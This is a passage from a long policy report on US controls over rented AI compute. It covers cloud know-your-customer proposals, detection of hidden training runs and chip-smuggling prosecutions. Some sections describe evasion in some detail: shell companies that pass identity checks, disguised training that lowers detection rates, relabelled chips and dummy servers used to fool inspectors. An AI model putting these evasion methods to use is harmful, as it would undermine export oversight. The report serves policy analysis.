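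In January 2024, BIS published a proposal to carry out both orders. It would have required each American provider to write its own customer identification program, suited to its size and risks, and to certify every year that the program was up to date. The program would have covered every foreign account, including free trials. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or the customer last used it. The Secretary of Commerce could also have barred providers from serving a particular foreign person, or customers from a particular country, for up to a year at a time.

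Providers would have had to report a training run within 15 days, giving the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, the type of chip and the customer's precautions against theft of the model. BIS planned to set the size of a reportable run later. Biden's order had used 10²⁶ operations as an interim figure. A customer renting 12,000,000 TPP and reaching 35 per cent of peak speed would need about 12 years to reach that figure, so at that threshold the reports would have covered only much larger customers.

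The proposal also left out much of the market that now worries US officials. It applied to American companies, and BIS agreed with commenters that it should not cover their foreign subsidiaries. Neither a Malaysian company nor an American provider's Malaysian subsidiary would have had to check its customers when renting out its own chips.

BIS estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range was wide because the agency did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate counted 25 main providers, and the high estimate added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them did not sell cloud services. The estimates work out at roughly $11,000 to $93,000 per company.

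Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) counted 522 submissions and predicted that BIS would issue a final rule, but none appears to have followed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Latham & Watkins' guide for cloud companies, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), recommended customer screening as a precaution against future rules. Commerce could still revive the proposal under Trump's 2021 order.

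### What providers and critics objected to

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, argued that the definition of infrastructure was so vague that it could cover blogging platforms and cloud storage. It also pointed out that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, so Americans would have to prove their identity too.

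The coalition thought that BIS had greatly underestimated the work by assuming that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. In a 2022 survey, banks said that a review took them between 31 and 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. Fenergo, which published the survey, sells software for such reviews, so it has some interest in reporting high figures. The coalition also quoted the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure and might cause friction with allies.

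ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the technology industry, concentrated on evasion and privacy in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It argued that hackers would get around identity checks by using stolen identities, shell companies or accounts bought from people who had already passed. Providers would also have to store scans of identity documents, which hackers might then steal. ITIF doubted that American privacy law allowed providers to hand over customer records routinely without a warrant or subpoena.

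ITIF expected the European Union to act against the rule. European data protection authorities were already examining whether American cloud companies could protect Europeans' data from the US government. France had cited the same concern to justify a security label that in effect excluded American providers.

BIS had tried to address some of these concerns in the proposal. It dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers, limited who could see the records, and offered exemptions to providers with good anti-abuse programs. On European privacy law, it said only that the information was either unprotected or covered by exceptions.

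The objections about cost and stolen identities are much stronger for small accounts than for large ones, though shell companies are a problem at any size. A $500 review would use up more than two years of revenue from a customer who pays $20 a month for a web server. Even a $4,500 review would cost only about 0.1% of the value of the Singapore company's $4.4 million order. A hacker may need a server for an afternoon and can pay with a stolen credit card, but nobody can rent 1,000 AI chips for three months that way.

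### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim, then at Harvard and the Centre for the Governance of AI, had proposed a scheme that would have avoided most of the cost by leaving out small customers. They wanted to set the initial threshold at about the number of operations needed to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so that the scheme would affect only a handful of customers. Officials would have reviewed the threshold regularly.

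A provider already records chip-hours for billing and could convert them into operations. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the limit. If the customer had not passed the check by the time it reached the limit, the provider would end its access. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a customer renting 300 B200s would use up the allowance like this, if the provider counted every chip at full speed:

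- 6.5 × 10²² operations a day
- 50 per cent of the limit after 77 days
- 80 per cent after 123 days
- the full limit after 154 days

The November 2026 rule limits the rate of computing, not the total amount. A limit on the total would catch long, slow training runs, but it would eventually also catch a business that used a modest number of chips for ordinary work.

Egan and Heim opposed a general ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would take business from American providers and push China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere. They preferred to use the checks to learn what Chinese customers were doing, and to require licences for large rentals to companies on the Entity List. They cited work from the same year on restricting particular military or intelligence customers, by Hanna Dohmen and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).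 The United States has since gone further than Egan and Heim recommended, because the November rule is not limited to companies on the Entity List.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for providers. They would secure their data centers, keep records of use, verify what customers told them and cut off those who broke the rules, much as airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. The checks would cover American customers training frontier models. They would also cover companies that train models on their own computers, since an AI developer could otherwise avoid the rules by building a data center. Heim and colleagues built the American scheme on Biden's order, so its revocation left their plan without a legal basis. They also warned that without matching rules elsewhere, developers would move to countries with less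 oversight.

### Approving the operator

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, put the main check on data center operators. It divided countries into three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, and embargoed countries such as China remained barred. Every other country had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

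Operators could install more than the allowance if BIS approved them in advance. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could get a single approval for sites in many countries. Companies with this approval had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power within the allied group and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American operator with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia. Companies from most other countries could apply for approval one country at a time.

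Approved operators had to meet the security standards that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. These covered the buildings and staff as well as the computers. The scheme allowed BIS to examine a limited number of operators closely and withdraw approval from any that let barred customers in. An operator's future supply of chips would have depended on its record.

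The country groups were unpopular with allies. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, and the European Commission expressed concern the day the groups were announced. The Trump administration cited the rule's effect on relations with dozens of "second-tier" countries as one reason for abandoning it in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

A replacement took another 18 months. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft regulation that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026). Two duties to check remote customers are now in force, both as conditions of chip licences.

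| Scheme | Who makes the check | Customers covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | American providers and their foreign resellers | All foreign customers | Never made final, as far as is known |
| Egan and Heim | Providers able to supply very large amounts of compute | Any customer near a limit on total operations | Research proposal |
| AI Diffusion Rule | BIS, through approval of operators | Operators wanting more than their country's allowance | Never enforced, now rescinded |
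| January 2026 rule on H200-class chips | Chinese buyers of the chips, and the exporters applying for licences | Remote users of those chips | In force |
| November 2026 rule | Data centers, chip exporters and foreign factories | Customers with owners in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country | In force |

### What the banks' experience suggests

American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the requirement until 1985, and few banks complied. That year the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, after which reports rose sharply. Customers responded by splitting their money into deposits below $10,000, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime.

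Banks' duties have since grown to include most of the steps listed above, and the cost has grown with them. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, another company that sells compliance services, estimates that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, and that institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion. The American figure is nearly 180 times the $229 million that the 2024 US budget proposed for the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that receives the banks' reports and is supposed to use them.

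The results of these checks look poor for the money spent. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze well under 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That figure leaves out crimes the checks prevented and cases where bank records helped convict someone, but it gives little reason to expect identity checks alone to stop a determined customer.

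Shell companies explain part of the failure. A buyer pays a local agent to register a company and appoint a director, who signs whatever the buyer sends. The registration, the director's passport and the office address are all real. A bank or cloud provider that checks the documents against the register will find that they match, because the only false statement is the one about who controls the company.

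A public register of true owners would help cloud providers identify their customers. FinCEN began collecting this information from companies in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The law reserved the database mainly for government agencies and banks, so cloud providers would not have had access to it anyway.

Cloud providers have some advantages over banks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, four large companies dominate the American market for rented infrastructure, whereas banks deal with enormous numbers of customers and payments. Egan and Heim expected that nearly all AI customers would use either far less than their limit or far more, and that the largest would have to negotiate contracts in advance. With so few customers to consider, officials could investigate suspicious ones themselves. A new company with three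 employees and no known investors would attract attention if it ordered 5,000 chips.

A cloud provider also has more time than a bank to discover a false identity. Money can pass through several banks in a day, and a bank that discovers the deception a week later is usually too late to recover it. A training run lasts weeks or months, so a provider that discovers the true owner halfway through can still stop the work, though the customer may already have copied a partly trained model.

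In other ways, banks are better placed than cloud providers to report on their customers. ITIF noted that a bank can see the transactions it reports on, while a cloud provider generally does not see what its customers run. Banks also have legal protection when they report a customer in good faith, which the 2024 proposal did not give cloud providers. Compute has no international equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards for banks and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them, or of the information exchange among 166 national financial intelligence units.

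Success also means something different for frontier compute than for money-laundering checks. Catching a larger share of criminal money is an improvement, even if most of it still gets through. With compute, missing one customer with 20,000 chips may matter more than correctly turning away a hundred small ones.

### Resellers and small rental firms

Many customers never deal with the company that owns the chips. A reseller rents a large block from a provider, divides it up and sells access under its own name. The provider sees one customer with, say, 3,000 chips. The reseller knows who its own customers are, but it has a commercial reason to keep their names from a provider that could sell to them directly.

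The 2024 proposal covered resellers as well as providers. American resellers would have counted as providers, with the same obligations. An American provider could have sold to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a customer identification program that met the same standard. The provider would have had to give BIS a copy of that program within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not corrected a failure. Resellers would also have reported large training runs to the provider, which would have passed the reports to BIS.

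This might not have covered a longer chain. BIS's explanation of the proposal described a foreign reseller as someone with an account at the American provider. Suppose a provider in Oregon sells to a reseller in Singapore, which sells to a second reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which sells to a company in Shanghai. The Singapore firm would have had to verify the Kuala Lumpur firm. But the Kuala Lumpur firm, the only one that knew about the Shanghai company, might not have had to verify anyone.

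The November 2026 rule requires an operator to look beyond the first reseller. But the licence requirement applies to the chips, so a reseller that owns none may have no licence to apply for. BIS extends the duty to any "other party making the transfer", and could argue that a reseller who brings in a Shanghai customer fits that description. If the reseller does not, the operator bears the legal risk for a customer list it has never seen. The operator can protect itself with a contract that requires resellers to name their final customers and those customers' ultimate parents, and lets it audit the answers.

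Small rental firms have the opposite problem, because they may know the customer well but have little reason to turn it away. If a firm owns 1,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to one company, refusing that company would cost the firm four-fifths of its income. The same contract would be a small share of a large cloud provider's income. Small firms are also less likely to have staff who can read foreign company registers.

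Egan and Heim expected their scheme to fall mainly on companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which could afford it. The November limit also affects much smaller operators. BIS could help them by checking ownership itself and publishing the results, or by approving specialist firms to do it.

Providers could also share information about their customers, since a customer may rent from several of them. Egan and Heim noted that US competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, and suggested private set intersection, in which two companies scramble their customer lists so that they can find the names on both without revealing any others. The method finds only exact matches, so providers would have to compare customers' ultimate parent companies as well as their names.

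## What a cloud provider can tell about the work its computers do

Whether a rule applies sometimes depends on the work a customer does as well as who the customer is. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a provider with a large Chinese customer may need to know what that customer runs. Laws on AI models also depend on the work, because they apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Providers generally do not read their customers' programs or data, but they measure many other things to run their machines and bill for them.

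### What providers record

Heim and colleagues sorted this information into categories, using providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours, data stored or moved in and out | Yes | The most compute a customer could have used |
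| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines worked together |
| Machine readings | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | The type of work, and how hard the chips worked |
| Content | Programs, training data, the model itself | No | Which model the customer ran, and for what purpose |

A customer can hardly falsify the billing records, because the provider produces them. Providers promise in their contracts to look at a customer's content only with permission, when they must do so to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them.

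Customers can also encrypt stored data and data in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Confidential computing uses protections built into the hardware to keep data secure during that work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's recent chips. The main processor encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the provider's software never holds, and the hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips. The customer can first check signed reports from the hardware about its state, a process called attestation.

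If a customer used confidential computing, a provider that received a court order could hand over billing and power records but not a readable copy of the model. Confidential computing can slow AI work substantially, especially training on large amounts of data, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

### How training differs from use

When someone uses a language model, the chips pass the request forward through the model's layers to produce each new piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how every parameter should change, and then an update that makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

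A large training run also has a rhythm. All the chips calculate, exchange results and start again, often about once a second, and their power draw falls during each exchange. A chatbot service has no such steady rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times. Network traffic is another clue, because training chips exchange a lot of data with one another and little with the internet.

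In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well such signals work. They collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise machine-learning training from these readings.

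Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, use of a finished model and non-AI work.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied using a meter on a whole facility's power supply to detect AI training. They simulated the power draw and wrote a program that tracks the rhythm of training even as it speeds up and slows down.

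A customer can disguise training as other work, usually by accepting slower or less efficient training. All three teams tested disguised training as well.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | One chip | Simulated facility |
| Undisguised work | 98.2% classified correctly | 97% classified correctly | At least 96% of training detected in five minutes |
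| Training in the hardest disguise | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% in a day |

Rahman and Tajdari got their lowest figures from disguises that they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector. They detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several chips, and training of this kind matters more for large models. Disguise also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, and the disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' detection method needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result in a small training run.

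These results favour the detector, but none comes from a commercial cloud. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, one job accounts for 90 per cent of the facility's peak AI power. Many customers may share a real data centre, so a meter on the whole building would probably be much less useful than one on each customer's racks. The program also detects a regular rhythm, and processing a large batch of documents with a finished model can produce a rhythm similar to that of training.

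False alarms would be common if providers checked every customer. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. If a provider checked 1,000 jobs, 20 of which were undeclared training, a detector with the same error rates would flag all or nearly all of the 20, along with about 30 jobs that were not training. Watching for longer reduces false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues kept them to about one or two in a thousand by combining a day's readings.

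How trustworthy the readings are depends on who might want to falsify them. The provider, and usually not the customer, controls the software that collects them, so a provider hiding a customer from the government could replace them with false ones. External probes avoid this problem, but someone has to install and guard them.

### Rules tied to the size of a training run

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Its other duties include reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order their recall. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

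President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, made developers report their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 133 times the rate the November 2026 limit allows at 16 bits.

California has since adopted the same figure of 10²⁶ in its law SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run (JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*). The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). New York enacted a similar law in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's more closely (IAPP, *The new frontier*).

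These thresholds can go out of date too. JD Supra cites a projection that about 30 models will be above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. California's technology department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes (Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)).

Neither state law imposes any duties on cloud providers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have, but it never became law, as the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Developers therefore calculate their own totals.

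### Estimating a run from usage records

A provider could check a developer's total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that needs little more than billing records:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days and uses 16-bit numbers:

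- 60 days is 5.18 million seconds
- 5,000 × 5.18 million × 989.5 trillion = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed
- At 35 per cent of full speed, the total is 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimate is just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent either way, so the true figure could be between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵. The run would pass the threshold at any speed above 39 per cent of the peak.

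Assumptions about how much of their peak speed chips reach vary. The European Commission uses 50 per cent in its examples. Heim and colleagues assumed 34 per cent when they calculated that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. But at 34 per cent of the H100's published 16-bit speed, 60,000 chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10²⁶.

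*Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a language model adapted for legal work, shows how much measuring utilisation can change an estimate of the computation used. The developers used about 88,000 chip-hours on B200s. Measured utilisation was 65 per cent of the maximum, which gave 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A standard assumption of 30 per cent would have given less than half as much.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, so a customer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could double its FLOP total on the same chips.

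A provider cannot tell from billing records which hours count. The Commission excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger model used to train a smaller one, but much of this looks like ordinary training to the provider.

Still, a provider can use a rough estimate to check what a customer declares. Suppose the customer with 5,000 H100s declared a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training would take 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about 3 per cent of what the chips could have done. The provider could reasonably ask what the customer used the remaining capacity for.

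### Why the line between training and use is fading

Models now do more of their work after the main training run. Many reason at length before they answer, and this extra compute can make up for less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length. None of the training thresholds it compares imposes any duty on the compute a model uses to answer.

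*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (March 2025) found that many methods of using more compute to answer questions reached a plateau, which limited the problem. It proposed keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models given further training to benefit from long calculation. A provider could estimate the total compute for such a model but would have trouble recognising the further training.

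That is because developers increasingly train models on the models' own output. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at problems look to a provider like ordinary use. These attempts took up about four-fifths of the compute in the INTELLECT-2 project, so a provider that counted only what looked like training would have recorded about a fifth of it.

The European Commission tries to cover the compute used to generate training data. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their* (2025) describes a harder case, in which AI agents keep learning as they work, so training and use happen together.

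The November rule largely avoids the difficulty because its limit covers compute for any purpose. But its exemption for recommender systems again requires identifying the work, which is harder in this case. Companies both train and run recommender systems, so a detector that separates training from use would not show whether a customer qualified. None of the three experiments was designed to recognise recommender systems.

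### Proof from the hardware or the customer

Because readings alone cannot settle such questions, researchers have proposed ways for customers and chips to supply better evidence.

| Proposal | What it would show | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protected chip readings | Whether a chip was probably training a model | A way to read and sign the figures that the operator cannot alter |
| Attested software | Which software ran, and selected facts about the work | Tools tested on large commercial jobs |
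| Workload certificates | Whether the work matched the customer's description | New firmware and a secure start-up process that nobody can switch off |
| Signed receipts for every job | How much compute each job used, and how much is unexplained | A finished hardware design |
| Repeating part of a job | Whether the customer ran the job it declared | A data center that both sides trust |
| Small groups of chips with slow outside links | That the groups could not train a large model together | Inspection of the links |

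Attested software is closest to use, because current chips can already prove what they are running. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought a customer might use this to prove it had run a particular safety test without revealing its model, but the method was still unproven in commercial use. A company claiming the recommender exemption might similarly prove that it ran an approved program, though someone would first have to inspect and approve that program.

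*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a further step, called workload certificates. Customers would declare whether each job was training or use and where in memory they kept the model and data, and the hardware would check the declaration. Manufacturers could probably add the necessary protections to existing chips through firmware updates, but hardware companies' earlier attempts to lock their devices this way had exploitable flaws.

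*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts that would let a data center prove it had not run a large hidden job. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If receipts account for 6.9 million of them, any hidden job used at most 300,000 chip-hours, or about 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed and 16 bits. That would rule out a hidden run above the EU threshold in those 30 days. This only works if the inspector knows about every chip in the data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the wider hardware design as still at an early stage.

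The last two proposals in the table come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) and need less new hardware. To repeat part of a job, a customer would have to give its program and data to the trusted data center, which many companies would resist. Slow links between groups of chips would avoid that, but they are a weaker barrier than they were when the paper appeared. Groups of eight chips have since trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet, so inspectors would have to keep the links much slower than ordinary internet connections.

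## How violations have been found and punished

All the known prosecutions over powerful computers have concerned hardware sent somewhere it was not allowed to go. Investigators traced servers, shipping papers and payments, and the defendants had usually lied about the destination. No case about renting remote access to such computers is publicly known, and the evidence in one would be different.

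### From a tip to a penalty

Officials often learn of a violation by luck. A Russian minister announced one in 1997. Singapore's police opened their inquiry into AI servers in 2025 after an anonymous tip, according to The Straits Times' *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025). Reporters also find cases. ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

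Agents in BIS's Office of Export Enforcement often work with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. If the evidence supports criminal charges, federal prosecutors take the case to a grand jury. BIS can also act without a criminal court, and it can move faster when it has less to prove.

| Action | What the government must show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt, that the defendant broke the rules knowing the conduct was unlawful | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation |
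| Civil penalty | That a violation probably occurred, with proof of knowledge only where the rule requires it | Up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger |
| Temporary denial order | That the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation | No dealings in American exports, usually for 180 days at first |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that the company acts against US security or foreign policy interests | A licence requirement for American goods, with no end date |

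Prosecutors usually add charges of smuggling, conspiracy or obstruction, which don't require them to prove every detail of the export rules. Evidence of concealment also helps prosecutors, because people who believe a shipment is legal have little reason to disguise it.

### Supercomputers in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Changsha

In January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced that his nuclear weapons laboratories had acquired American supercomputers. Arzamas-16, in the closed city now called Sarov, had obtained IBM computers through an intermediary. Chelyabinsk-70, in Snezhinsk, had bought four machines from Silicon Graphics, which said it had understood that they were for environmental research.

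The Chinese case began in December 1996, when a reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a server in Hong Kong to a civilian scientific institute in China. The machine went instead to a military institute in Changsha, in Hunan province. American officials asked for it back, and China returned it in November 1997, while Russia kept its machines.

| Buyer | Machines | Case settled | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
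| Arzamas-16 | 17 IBM RS/6000 computers (early accounts said 16) | July 1998 | $8.5 million criminal fine |
| Chelyabinsk-70 | Four Silicon Graphics Challenge L systems | January 2003 | $1 million criminal fine and $182,000 civil penalty |
| Changsha institute | One Sun server | December 2003 | $291,000 civil penalty, which also covered exports to Egypt |

An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts and paid the maximum fine of $500,000 on each. The $8.5 million total was less than an hour's share of IBM's 1998 revenue of $81.7 billion. Civil penalties were even smaller, because Congress had let the main export law lapse in 1994 and the emergency powers that replaced it capped them at around $10,000 per violation.

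The IBM case took about 18 months from Mikhailov's announcement, and the other two took six or seven years. By the time those two ended, the licensing level had risen to 190,000 MTOPS. The penalties could still deter other exporters, but they came too late to affect what the laboratories could do.

The investigations also delayed public scrutiny. Harold Johnson of GAO told senators in September 1998 that his auditors had not examined the Russian and Chinese shipments because the Commerce and Justice Departments and the Customs Service were investigating them, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Congress had already responded to the shipments with the 1998 notification law, before auditors could study how the old rules had failed.

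Corporate penalties have grown since. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over about $45 million in sales to a Chinese military university, also in Changsha.

### Relabelled chips

The AI chip prosecutions have mostly been against individuals and small trading companies. *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a December 2025 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes a Texas case that investigators called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Wire transfers of more than $50 million from China helped pay for them.

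Prosecutors allege that a related group worked as follows:

1. Buyers acting for others ordered chips and said that they were for American customers, or for customers in countries that needed no licence.
2. The sellers shipped the chips to several warehouses in the United States.
3. Workers removed the Nvidia labels and put on new ones with the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN".
4. The group filled in export papers that described the chips as generic computer parts, and sent or tried to send them to China and Hong Kong.

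Agents arrested two more men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company and allegedly arranged for inspectors to check the relabelled chips without saying where the chips were going. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison, and Hsu and Gong face up to 10.

Hsu's sentencing was set for 18 February 2026. A month earlier, BIS had begun to consider licences for H200s, one of the two chips Hsu had smuggled. The change did not excuse Hsu, who had no licence, but it made the harm harder to describe. Prosecutors had called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority", yet by May the government had approved about 880,000 H200-class chips for Chinese buyers.

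Some of the prosecuted shipments were small by the standard of the new rental limit. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent China 400 Nvidia A100s, with a combined TPP of about 2 million. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can now rent six times that much computing power from a single data center abroad without anyone needing a licence.

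### Dummy servers

A much larger case involves people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer". Fortune (2026) identified it as Supermicro and noted that prosecutors had not accused the company itself, though it had broken export rules before.

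According to the charges, Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors called Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

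When Supermicro's compliance staff audited Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants had allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of servers. They later used some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas.

Such a warehouse could pass inspection if the officer only compared serial numbers with an invoice. Asking staff to switch on a few randomly chosen servers would probably have exposed it. Software that makes each chip report its identity might also have exposed it, although a smuggler can explain missing reports by saying that the servers are still in their boxes.

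Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to obstructing justice and to conspiring to break the export rules, smuggle goods and defraud the United States (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty. The judge moved his trial from November to March 2027 after the defence learned of a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. On 8 December a court unsealed a new indictment that added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

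The alleged scheme began around October 2023, so a March 2027 trial would start almost three and a half years later. By comparison, DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 57 days.

In another large case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest on 1 October of Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. Lui allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

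Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers made by Dell and Supermicro. By July 2026 it had charged four people and four companies, three of which belong to a group called Aperia, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). Each fraud offence carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the American export offence.

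### How many chips get through

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators discovered. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its researchers relied on press reports of particular deals and other indirect evidence, so the range is wide. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

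The dollar figures can be turned into rough numbers of chips. Suppose a server with eight leading chips costs $450,000:

- $1 billion buys about 2,200 servers, or 18,000 chips. At that pace smugglers would bring in about 71,000 a year.
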